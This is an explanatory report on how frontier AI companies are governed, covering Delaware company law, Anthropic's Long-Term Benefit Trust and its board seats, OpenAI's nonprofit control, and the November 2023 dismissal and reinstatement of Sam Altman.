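# Governance Structures as Demands on AI Companies: Safety Boards, Trusts and Nonprofit Control

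## How AI companies are controlled, and what critics ask them to change

A company's governance structure determines who elects its directors, whom those directors must serve, and which decisions people outside management can block. The subject usually interests investors and lawyers, but it has drawn wider public attention in artificial intelligence because a few companies build the most capable systems, and some of their leaders think the technology could go catastrophically wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to the Reuters report in The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

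Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ask the companies to promise certain conduct, such as testing models before release. They also ask for changes in who holds power there, through independent safety committees, trusts that elect directors, or control by a nonprofit. These arrangements are hard to understand without knowing some basic company law.

### How a Delaware company works

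Anthropic, OpenAI's for-profit company and Google's parent Alphabet are all Delaware corporations. In such a company, the stockholders elect a board of directors, which sets policy and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. Stockholders own the company but do not run it. According to Open Casebook, an online law text, the authority to manage belongs exclusively to the board. This rule comes from Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which places every corporation under its board's direction unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. Stockholders still vote on a few fundamental acts, and *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, a legal reference work, lists charter amendments among them.

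A stockholder who thinks a product is dangerous cannot order the chief executive to hold it back. The stockholder can try to elect different directors, who can then give the order or replace the chief executive. Less conventional governing bodies can face the same limit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects directors at the company, but an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap for its 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee.

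The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the company's public founding document. It sets out the classes of stock and the votes that go with each, and those votes need not follow the money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that the company filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, shows how far apart the two can drift. Members of the public buy Class A shares, with one vote each. Business partners mostly hold Anthropic's Class N shares, which have the same economic rights and no general vote. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single Class F share with no economic rights at all and 50.1% of the general vote. A majority of the seven directs that share, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people acting together can carry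 an ordinary stockholder vote. (The Trust has its own Class T share, which elects directors and does little else.)

Directors also owe fiduciary duties of loyalty and care "to the corporation and its stockholders", according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Loyalty means putting the company's interests before their own, and care means being diligent in making decisions. When directors meet both duties, courts generally defer to their business judgment. The board of an ordinary company therefore has considerable freedom to be cautious about a dangerous product, since a disaster would hurt stockholders too. It has less freedom when caution costs stockholders money without benefiting them.

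### Legal forms that put a mission beside profit

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors, under *§ 362. Public benefit corporation defined* (2021) of the Delaware Code, must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how a PBC differs from an ordinary company, in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty. A PBC's directors could have considered the public's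 interest, but they would not have had to put it first, because the statute requires a balance and lets the board decide how much weight each interest gets. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the PBC form makes it lawful for directors to weigh the public interest, but that the company did not think this was enough for the problems it expected. Only a narrow group may sue over how a board strikes the balance.

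A nonprofit parent is a charity that controls a for-profit company. It has no stockholders, and its directors owe their loyalty to its stated mission, so in principle it can tell its subsidiary to give up profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and named the charity the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. It held only 26% of the equity when the deal closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held roughly 47%.

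In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property and must manage it for somebody else, usually named people who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. In a purpose trust, such as Anthropic's, the trustees manage the property to achieve a stated aim instead. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes five voting trustees who serve one-year terms and whose property is in effect the power to choose directors. Their purpose mirrors the company's own, which is to combine profit with the mission and with the interests of people the company affects, so they are not there to put safety above everything else. Because nobody has a personal reason to police a purpose trust, Delaware law lets the trust document name enforcers. Anthropic's names the company itself and groups of long-standing, sufficiently large stockholders.

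### Asking for a promise, or for a different decider

A behavioural pledge is a company's promise to do or not do something. A structural demand is a request that the company change who makes its decisions, who appoints those people, or whom they must serve. Someone afraid of reckless releases might ask a company either to promise to delay unsafe models or to give an independent committee the power to delay them.

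The argument for structural demands is that management can rewrite its own safety promises, so someone else should make the decision. Suppose a safety test gives an ambiguous result a week before a launch, and a competitor has just released something better. If the company has only promised not to release unsafe products, the executives who want the launch also decide whether the result counts as unsafe and whether a quick fix is enough. If neither answer suits them, they can change the promise. If a committee makes the decision, the executives have to convince people who did not build the product and, ideally, do not profit from it.

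OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written strategy for deciding when a model is safe to release, includes a commitment to work with third parties on evaluations. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that in this document the company says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside. The older framework remains in effect, so OpenAI has not withdrawn the commitment. But OpenAI wrote both documents, and the weaker one is the one that exposes it to penalties under Californian law. By contrast, a new policy document cannot remove the backing for the committee that can stop an OpenAI release, because the committee's power is part of the undertakings that the attorneys general of California and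 Delaware obtained before they allowed the 2025 restructuring.

Outsiders have more trouble judging a governance structure than a pledge. A pledge names an outcome, and outsiders can sometimes see whether the company delivered it. But if a committee with the power to delay releases approves every one of them, outsiders can't tell whether it had good reasons. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge all AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano, 2026).

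The main doubt about structural demands, however, is that management may design, staff and amend the structure meant to restrain it. Anthropic chose the Trust's first trustees, and its outside counsel drafted the terms. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to design its original structure, in which directors had no duty to make money for investors. After the 2025 restructuring, the Foundation and the company it controls had almost the same directors, so the Foundation's board was largely supervising itself. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes these directors as people who "largely defer to Altman".

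Formal power can also fail when management has not rigged the governance structure. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the lesson that real power in an AI company may not match its governing documents, and that a trust agreement could leave trustees powerless without anyone intending it.

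Defenders reasonably reply that no company will give outsiders a veto without conditions, and that the Anthropic Trust's designers wanted trustees to be accountable as well as independent. Morley and colleagues call the Trust a "modest experiment". Management also doesn't always set the terms alone. The two attorneys general secured 20 concessions from OpenAI, including a requirement to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, which led to Christiano's appointment. He wrote on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, which suggests he is independent of management.

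So the doubt applies more to particular structures than to the idea of oversight bodies. A committee that the chief executive can dissolve at will constrains the company about as much as a pledge does. It is a considerably stronger constraint if the chief executive cannot choose its members, remove them or withhold information from them. Real arrangements mostly fall somewhere between.

### Who elects the directors at the leading companies

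The five companies below differ most in whether anyone besides ordinary stockholders chooses board members. The entries describe the companies as of late 2026, after Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq.

| Company | Who elects the directors | Safety body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | The Trust elects three of seven and nominates a fourth; stockholders elect three | Safety and risk committee of the company's board |
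| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns it; Alphabet's stockholders elect Alphabet's board | Any such body answers to Alphabet |
| Meta | Stockholders, with Mark Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | Any such body answers to Meta's board |
| xAI | SpaceX owns it; SpaceX's stockholders elect SpaceX's board, with power concentrated in Elon Musk | Any such body answers to SpaceX |

Anthropic's filing describes the directors whom the Trust elects as a majority of the board. That majority depends on the seventh seat, which the Trust cannot fill or vacate without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to Boston 25 News. Nasdaq does not require an independent nominating committee at a "controlled company," one in which a single holder has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, and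 it has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, The Standard reported. Anthropic's safety committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

At Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, safety bodies get their authority from the board or the managers it appoints, who can withdraw it unless a charter or contract prevents this. Ordinary stockholders have little influence at these companies. Meta spent years resisting activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, The Straits Times reported, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject. xAI no longer has a separate owner to lobby because Musk merged it into SpaceX (Arroyo, 2026, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*).

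### What to ask of any oversight body

A name such as "trust" or "safety committee" reveals very little about how much a body can constrain a company. Seven questions reveal more.

- Who appoints it? If management picked the founding members, it matters whether they now choose their own successors and how much of a say management keeps. Anthropic's trustees select new trustees, but they must consult the company's directors and chief executive when they do.
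- Whom does it serve? Members may owe their duty to stockholders, to a mission or to a mixture. On safety and security matters OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission. OpenAI has not published where it thinks "safety and security" ends, so nobody outside can tell how often that duty applies.
- What can it stop? A body might be able to block a release, a training run or a contract, or it might only be able to replace the people who decide. The Trust's power is of the indirect sort: if trustees disagree with a decision, they have to go through the effort of changing directors, as Gadinis put it.
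- What can it see? Anthropic's trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, and the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidences or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Staff matter as much as rights. The members of OpenAI's committee are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company.
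- Who can abolish it? A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. The majority required grows over time, so the same body may be fragile in one year and sturdy a few years later.
- Who can enforce its rules? Stockholders, a state attorney general or the company itself may have the right to go to court. If only the company can complain, a company that breaks the rules has nothing to fear.
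- What can outsiders check? Charters are public, and this is more useful than it sounds. The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports on copies that its writer simply obtained from the State of Delaware. Anthropic's lawyers had written only of "fundraising milestones" that would enlarge the Trust's share of the board, whereas the charter had a figure, $6 billion in total funds raised. Contracts and board resolutions are harder to get at. Critics are still asking OpenAI to release the board resolution that defines what its safety committee may do.

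## Electing and removing the directors

The strongest power of Anthropic's trustees is electing and removing some of the company's directors. The trustees can also ask for information and give advice, but directors have more reason to listen to people who can remove them. OpenAI's nonprofit has a wider version of the same power. How much influence this power gives either body depends on details that summaries of the rules tend to leave out, such as whether the seats have been filled and how many votes a decision needs.

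### How Anthropic's Trust works

Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that its board chose the original five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, after a year-long search. The trustees elect all later members to one-year terms. Morley and colleagues compare this to how a nonprofit hospital's directors choose new directors, and say the short terms are meant to make trustees reassess one another often. Annual elections may remove a trustee who neglects the job, but they may also remove one who is right about something when the others disagree. A Delaware trust institution also serves as a trustee, but it has only administrative duties, which keep the Trust under Delaware law.

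The trustees act through Class T stock, which Anthropic created by amending its charter when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. Anthropic gave all of this stock to the Trust, and only its holder can elect and remove certain directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops, the Trust held 1,000 of the shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one. The merger did not weaken the Trust, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class as a whole. The remaining share pays its holder nothing, and the trustees cannot sell it.

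In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and the company often pays directors in stock, so nearly all the pressure on directors comes from investors. In making its case for the Trust, Anthropic argued that this matters more when a company has large externalities, meaning effects on people who have no contract with it. Customers and suppliers can bargain over prices and terms, but members of the public harmed by a national security failure can't. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation did not give such people any power over its directors.

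Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which would consider the mission as well as profit when choosing directors. It expected the trustees to stay out of everyday business and ordinary commercial strategy and to focus on extreme events. For example, they could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks when a quick launch would be more profitable.

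This is a good argument for letting someone besides investors choose directors, but a weaker one for expecting these particular trustees to choose well or to use the power when it matters. Anthropic conceded this when it said it was not yet ready to recommend the Trust to others.

### Seats that filled late

Anthropic gave the Trust its board seats in stages because it thought a young company works best with few people to satisfy and wanted time to correct an untested design. The board had five seats in 2023, and the Trust's share was to rise from one to two and then to three as time passed or Anthropic raised money. Under the charter, the Trust would gain its third seat eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or on 24 May 2027 if that came sooner.

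The funding came in early, but the directors joined the board well after the planned dates. The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives September 2023 as the planned date for the first seat. TIME, which reviewed the incorporation documents in May 2024, gave July and November of that year for the second and third.

| Trust seat | Available from | Filled by | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
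| First | September 2023 | Jay Kreps, May 2024 | About 8 months |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 | About 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, February 2026 (inferred) | About 15 months |
| Fourth | After the board grew to seven seats | Vas Narasimhan, April 2026 | Unclear |
| Kreps's seat, vacated | 22 May 2026 | Still empty on 7 October 2026 | More than 4 months |

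Kreps runs the data company Confluent, and Hastings co-founded Netflix. Liddell's row carries a caveat because Anthropic did not say who had appointed him, which left readers to guess. By elimination, loops concluded that it must have been the Trust. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust in forum comments, at first thought the same, but then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president, as one of the Trust's directors. If he was right, the Trust's majority at that point included a member of the management it was supposed to check. By October, loops listed her among the directors elected by common stockholders.

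On either reading, the Trust's majority was brief. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust now made up most of the board, about 17 months after the Trust gained the right to a majority. Kreps stepped down on 22 May. (loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest.) So the Trust had its majority for less than six weeks of the nearly two years between November 2024 and early October 2026.

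Nobody outside the company knows why the seats took so long to fill. Finding qualified directors without conflicts of interest takes time, and the trustees were also short-handed. Paul Christiano, one of the original five, had left by April 2024 for a job in the US government, and his place was still empty at the end of May, according to TIME. Kingston counted only three trustees after Kreps's departure. None of this is evidence that management blocked a candidate. But trustees who thought they might soon have to overrule management would presumably have moved faster, and management loses nothing when a Trust seat is empty.

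### Seven seats and four votes

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Trust elected four of the company's seven directors, common stockholders elected two (Dario and Daniela Amodei), and investors with voting preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi. With all seven present, the Trust's directors could have outvoted the other three on anything, including who should be chief executive.

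Kreps's departure left three directors on each side. The charter let the chief executive break ties, which in effect gave Dario Amodei a second vote. loops notes that this applies only if he is a director and has no conflict of interest, so he presumably could not break a tie over his own dismissal. A tied motion to dismiss him would still have failed for lack of a majority. The trustees could have ended the deadlock at any time by electing another director. Anthropic filed confidentially for its flotation on 1 June, ten days after Kreps left, and the seat was still empty four months later.

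The flotation again changed who elects the directors. According to the Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, the Trust elects three directors, other stockholders elect three, and the Trust nominates the seventh, subject to the consent of the founder-influenced nominating committee.

Anthropic's description in its prospectus sounds more favourable to the Trust. On the cover, Anthropic says that the Trust can "generally" choose and dismiss the Class T directors, and that these directors will make up more than half of the board's "authorized members". The two accounts are compatible if the seventh seat is a Class T seat with a condition attached, since "generally" allows for that condition. "Authorized members" also includes vacant seats, so by that measure the Trust had a majority in the summer of 2026, even though its directors were only three of the six then serving.

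The table shows what different groups of directors could achieve at each stage, assuming that everyone votes.

| Directors voting together | Before the flotation, board full | Before the flotation, one Trust seat empty | After the flotation, board full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Trust's own choices | 4 of 7: win | 3 of 6: tie | 3 of 7: lose |
| Those elected by stockholders | 3 of 7: lose | 3 of 6: tie | 3 of 7: lose |
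| The Trust's choices and the seventh director | Does not apply | Does not apply | 4 of 7: win |
| Stockholders' choices and the seventh director | Does not apply | Does not apply | 4 of 7: win |
| The Trust's choices and one stockholder-elected director | 5 of 7: win | 4 of 6: win | 4 of 7: win |
| Stockholders' choices and one Trust director | 4 of 7: win | 4 of 6: win | 4 of 7: win |

(Two directors from each side also make four, as do two from one side, one from the other and the seventh director.)

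With their Class F share, the founders outvote all the Class A shares together, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out. If most of the founders agree, they therefore choose all three of the directors elected by stockholders other than the Trust. The founders and the Trust then have three directors each and need each other's agreement on the seventh.

Neither can put a loyalist in that seat over the other's objection. If they can't agree, the seat stays empty and the board is split three to three. This usually favors management, since a chief executive can carry on until a majority orders a change. If the tie-break survived the flotation, it would help him further.

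The seventh director is also fairly safe once appointed, because the trustees can't remove that person without the committee. Anthropic originally argued that most of its directors would be accountable to the Trust and would behave accordingly, but the trustees can now unconditionally remove only three of the seven. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, made the same point to the Associated Press, saying that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

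The balance could move back towards the Trust as the founders leave. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, the Trust would keep its appointment rights after the founders' special share is gone, while ordinary Class A holders would elect the other directors. At that stage, the board will split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.com. Investors would then probably need several annual meetings to replace all the directors they elect.

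The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust will "run Anthropic once enough founders leave", though he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. "Run" is too strong, since the Trust only picks directors. But he seems right that its influence will grow, provided that the trustees can more easily persuade a nominating committee without founders.

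### OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the whole board

Choosing directors is much simpler at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors through its Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's stock of the same name.

The nonprofit can also remove directors, but others can too, so a director could lose a seat without the nonprofit's agreement. The nonprofit would still choose the successor, and could pick someone with the same views as the removed director. A hostile group could therefore disrupt the board without gaining control of it.

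On paper this is far more control than Anthropic's trustees have. But the two boards overlap almost completely, so the people who would have to remove a failing director are mostly that director and their colleagues. Anthropic's trustees have fewer seats to fill, but they don't sit on the company's board, so they can replace a director without removing themselves.

Selling OpenAI shares to the public would not by itself change the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, which comes from its Class N stock and not from the size of its investment. New shares could shrink its 26% of the equity without reducing the number of seats it fills, and public investors could not elect directors. If OpenAI listed on Nasdaq, it would presumably count as a controlled company, as Anthropic does, and would not need an independent nominating committee.

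The risk is that investors might demand changes before buying shares. A scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that if the structure made it hard to float OpenAI at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to modify their October 2025 agreement. This is one person's forecast, and it depends on investors objecting to the structure.

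Anthropic's flotation offers mixed evidence on whether investors will accept unusual governance. Reuters put the company's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion even though a trust elects most of its board, so investors will evidently tolerate such arrangements. But a sufficiently large majority of Anthropic's investors can end the Trust's power, and OpenAI's investors have no equivalent right. The number of seats the Trust could fill freely also fell from four to three during the flotation.

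### Why the power is indirect

The flotation gave the trustees no direct say over the company's decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found nothing in the prospectus that lets them dismiss the chief executive directly, and they cannot order the company to hold back a model. Libnanews describes their role as appointing and advising, while the directors set strategy.

Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model that the trustees would consider dangerous. They would first have to find out in time, either by asking for information or because someone told them. They could then try to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could replace the three directors whose seats they control. Each new director would have to strike the balance that the law requires of a public benefit corporation's directors, rather than take the trustees' instructions, and might look at the same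 test results and decide that the release was fine. Even if all three agreed with the trustees, they would need a fourth vote before the board could tell the chief executive to stop the release, or replace him with someone who would.

Removing directors is also risky for the trustees unless they have replacements ready. If they dismissed their three directors in protest and left the seats empty, the directors elected by stockholders could easily win every later vote. The Trust has taken at least eight months to fill each seat whose opening date is known.

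The charter gives the trustees some warning of major events. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. The company must also give notice before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. Five days is enough to call directors and argue with them, but very little time to find new ones. The notice about models applies to transfers, which are different from ordinary product releases.

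There are still good reasons to keep the trustees' power indirect. The trustees are outsiders with other jobs, and people who see a company's work only occasionally could make bad decisions about individual products. Directors may also behave differently because they know who can remove them, in which case the power would work without anyone using it. Anthropic's argument relies heavily on this effect, which is plausible but very difficult to check, because a director who is cautious out of conviction looks the same from outside as one who is worried about the trustees.

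There is no public report of the Trust opposing Anthropic's management, whether by removing a director, electing one against management's wishes or getting a decision reversed. Kreps chose to step down. When the Trust chose Hastings, the Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, praised his leadership experience and philanthropy, and Daniela Amodei called him "an ideal addition to our board", according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Such praise is standard in these announcements and would read much the same whether the trustees had picked Hastings independently or from a list that management liked.

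The lack of open conflict could mean that the trustees and the company agree, that the trustees get their way quietly, or that they defer to the company. The Trust's documents require the trustees to consult the company on certain key matters, so an argument would probably begin in private. If the trustees dropped a candidate because the chief executive objected, the public would see only that another seat was empty.

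## Dismissing a chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit have openly opposed management. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. Much better evidence about the episode emerged in spring 2026, when several of the people involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. (The jury rejected Musk's claims, as Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported.)

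### The directors and their authority

The nonprofit had six directors at the time. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no OpenAI shares: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

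OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit the "overall governing body" for all of OpenAI's activities when it announced the dismissal. This structure, which OpenAI replaced in October 2025, gave investors no say in who ran the company. Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, testified that he did not know about the dismissal beforehand.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers paid Schizer for his testimony, but OpenAI's side does not dispute the point. The law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI found that the directors had acted within their discretion.

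Getting enough votes was harder, because a dismissal needed four of the six directors, so Sutskever and all three independent directors had to agree. Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn evidence from October 2025, he considered it infeasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman.

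### The five days

Sutskever testified that an independent director, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support his complaints. He wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to the three independent directors by self-deleting email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also took Brockman off the board but expected him to keep his job. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

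Over the weekend Murati tried to bring Altman back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary to employ OpenAI's staff, according to Nadella's testimony as reported by The American Bazaar.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these were among them.

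The directors also briefly considered merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei that weekend. He opposed the idea but found the other directors much more supportive. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

By Monday 20 November Microsoft had publicly offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's about 770 employees, according to press counts, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Sutskever was one of them, and Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal.

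Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Press reports that autumn had described a plan to let employees sell shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale would presumably have been cancelled if the company had collapsed.

On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair of a new three-person board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman thanked Microsoft for being "ready to welcome all of us".

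### What the directors said they were worried about

The directors explained little at the time, but their later accounts agree fairly well. Toner testified that they dismissed Altman over "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, Fortune (2026) reported. She also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. McCauley said that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. In her view, OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its leaders kept the board informed.

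Murati gave the most specific example. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Sutskever's memo had a section about this dispute, but under questioning he said that he had heard the story only from Murati, had never spoken to the lawyer involved, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

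Altman denies trying to deceive the board. He told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The court heard conflicting accounts of his honesty, and the verdict on Musk's claims did not settle which was right.

### The WilmerHale review

The new board appointed Taylor and Summers to oversee an investigation, and on 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings, but not the report itself.

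According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman. WilmerHale judged that the directors' public statement accurately described their decision and reasons. It found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and had neither warned important stakeholders nor given Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This leaves open whether the directors had good reason to dismiss him, since a board can have good reason to replace a chief executive without being obliged to.

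WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. This can be true even though it seems to conflict with Murati's testimony. The directors may have cared about the GPT-4 Turbo episode because they thought Altman had lied, whether or not the model was dangerous. But the distinction between dishonesty and safety matters less than the summary suggests for a board that is supposed to oversee safety, because directors can't judge whether a product is safe if they can't rely on what management tells them about safety reviews.

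The review was also limited by who oversaw it, however diligent WilmerHale was. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the agreement that reinstated Altman, and they were overseeing an inquiry into whether the old board had been right to dismiss him. Sutskever, who had no obvious motive to flatter them, said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but felt too far removed to judge the investigation itself. Some of the findings also favour the old board. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that Taylor told reporters that the review found the old board had "acted in good faith". But without the report, outsiders cannot see what evidence WilmerHale had about Altman's candour or how it weighed that evidence.

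### Legal power and practical power

A board's legal power consists of the decisions that the law and the company's documents allow, while its practical power depends on whether the people whose cooperation it needs will go along with those decisions. OpenAI's directors had ample legal power throughout. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three independent directors were a majority of the four who remained and could have refused to reinstate Altman.

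But the directors did not control what made OpenAI valuable. Its researchers could resign, and its money and computing power came largely from Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion. Sutskever told the court that without funding there is "no big computer". Nadella denied demanding Altman's return, and the reported testimony describes no threat to cut off computing power. Microsoft may not have needed to make one, because its job offer gave the staff another place to work.

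The offer also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. A director worried about reckless development might have accepted OpenAI's collapse to enforce the mission if its employees had scattered, but at Microsoft the employees would have continued the same work together, probably with plenty of computing power and without a nonprofit to answer to. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission and made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

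Microsoft could also have continued without OpenAI to some extent. Nadella had once told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He testified that he had been talking about technology, and that Microsoft would still have had its position in AI if OpenAI had imploded, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. But Microsoft estimated that moving the staff would have cost nearly $25 billion, almost twice what it had invested in OpenAI.

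Microsoft then influenced who joined OpenAI's new board. Altman and other OpenAI insiders asked Nadella about candidates. According to GeekWire, he objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella said that the board could have ignored him, which is legally true. But the board had just seen Microsoft offer to hire OpenAI's entire staff, so it would have had good reason to listen.

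The staff may have been right to resist. Hundreds of employees who knew the company well disagreed with four directors, one of whom soon changed his mind. Their resistance could equally have protected the company from a bad decision or protected Altman from accountability. Either way, the nonprofit's authority to dismiss the chief executive turned out to depend on the consent of his employees.

### Whether better preparation would have saved the decision

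Some people conclude instead that the directors could have won if they had prepared properly and explained themselves, and there is a lot of evidence for this. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo suggested speaking to several colleagues who might have known about Altman's conduct, but he never talked to the other directors about following this up, and he did not think to speak to some of the people whose experiences he described. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. After the vote he mostly stayed off the internet for the weekend, and at first he did not know about Microsoft's plan to hire the staff, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

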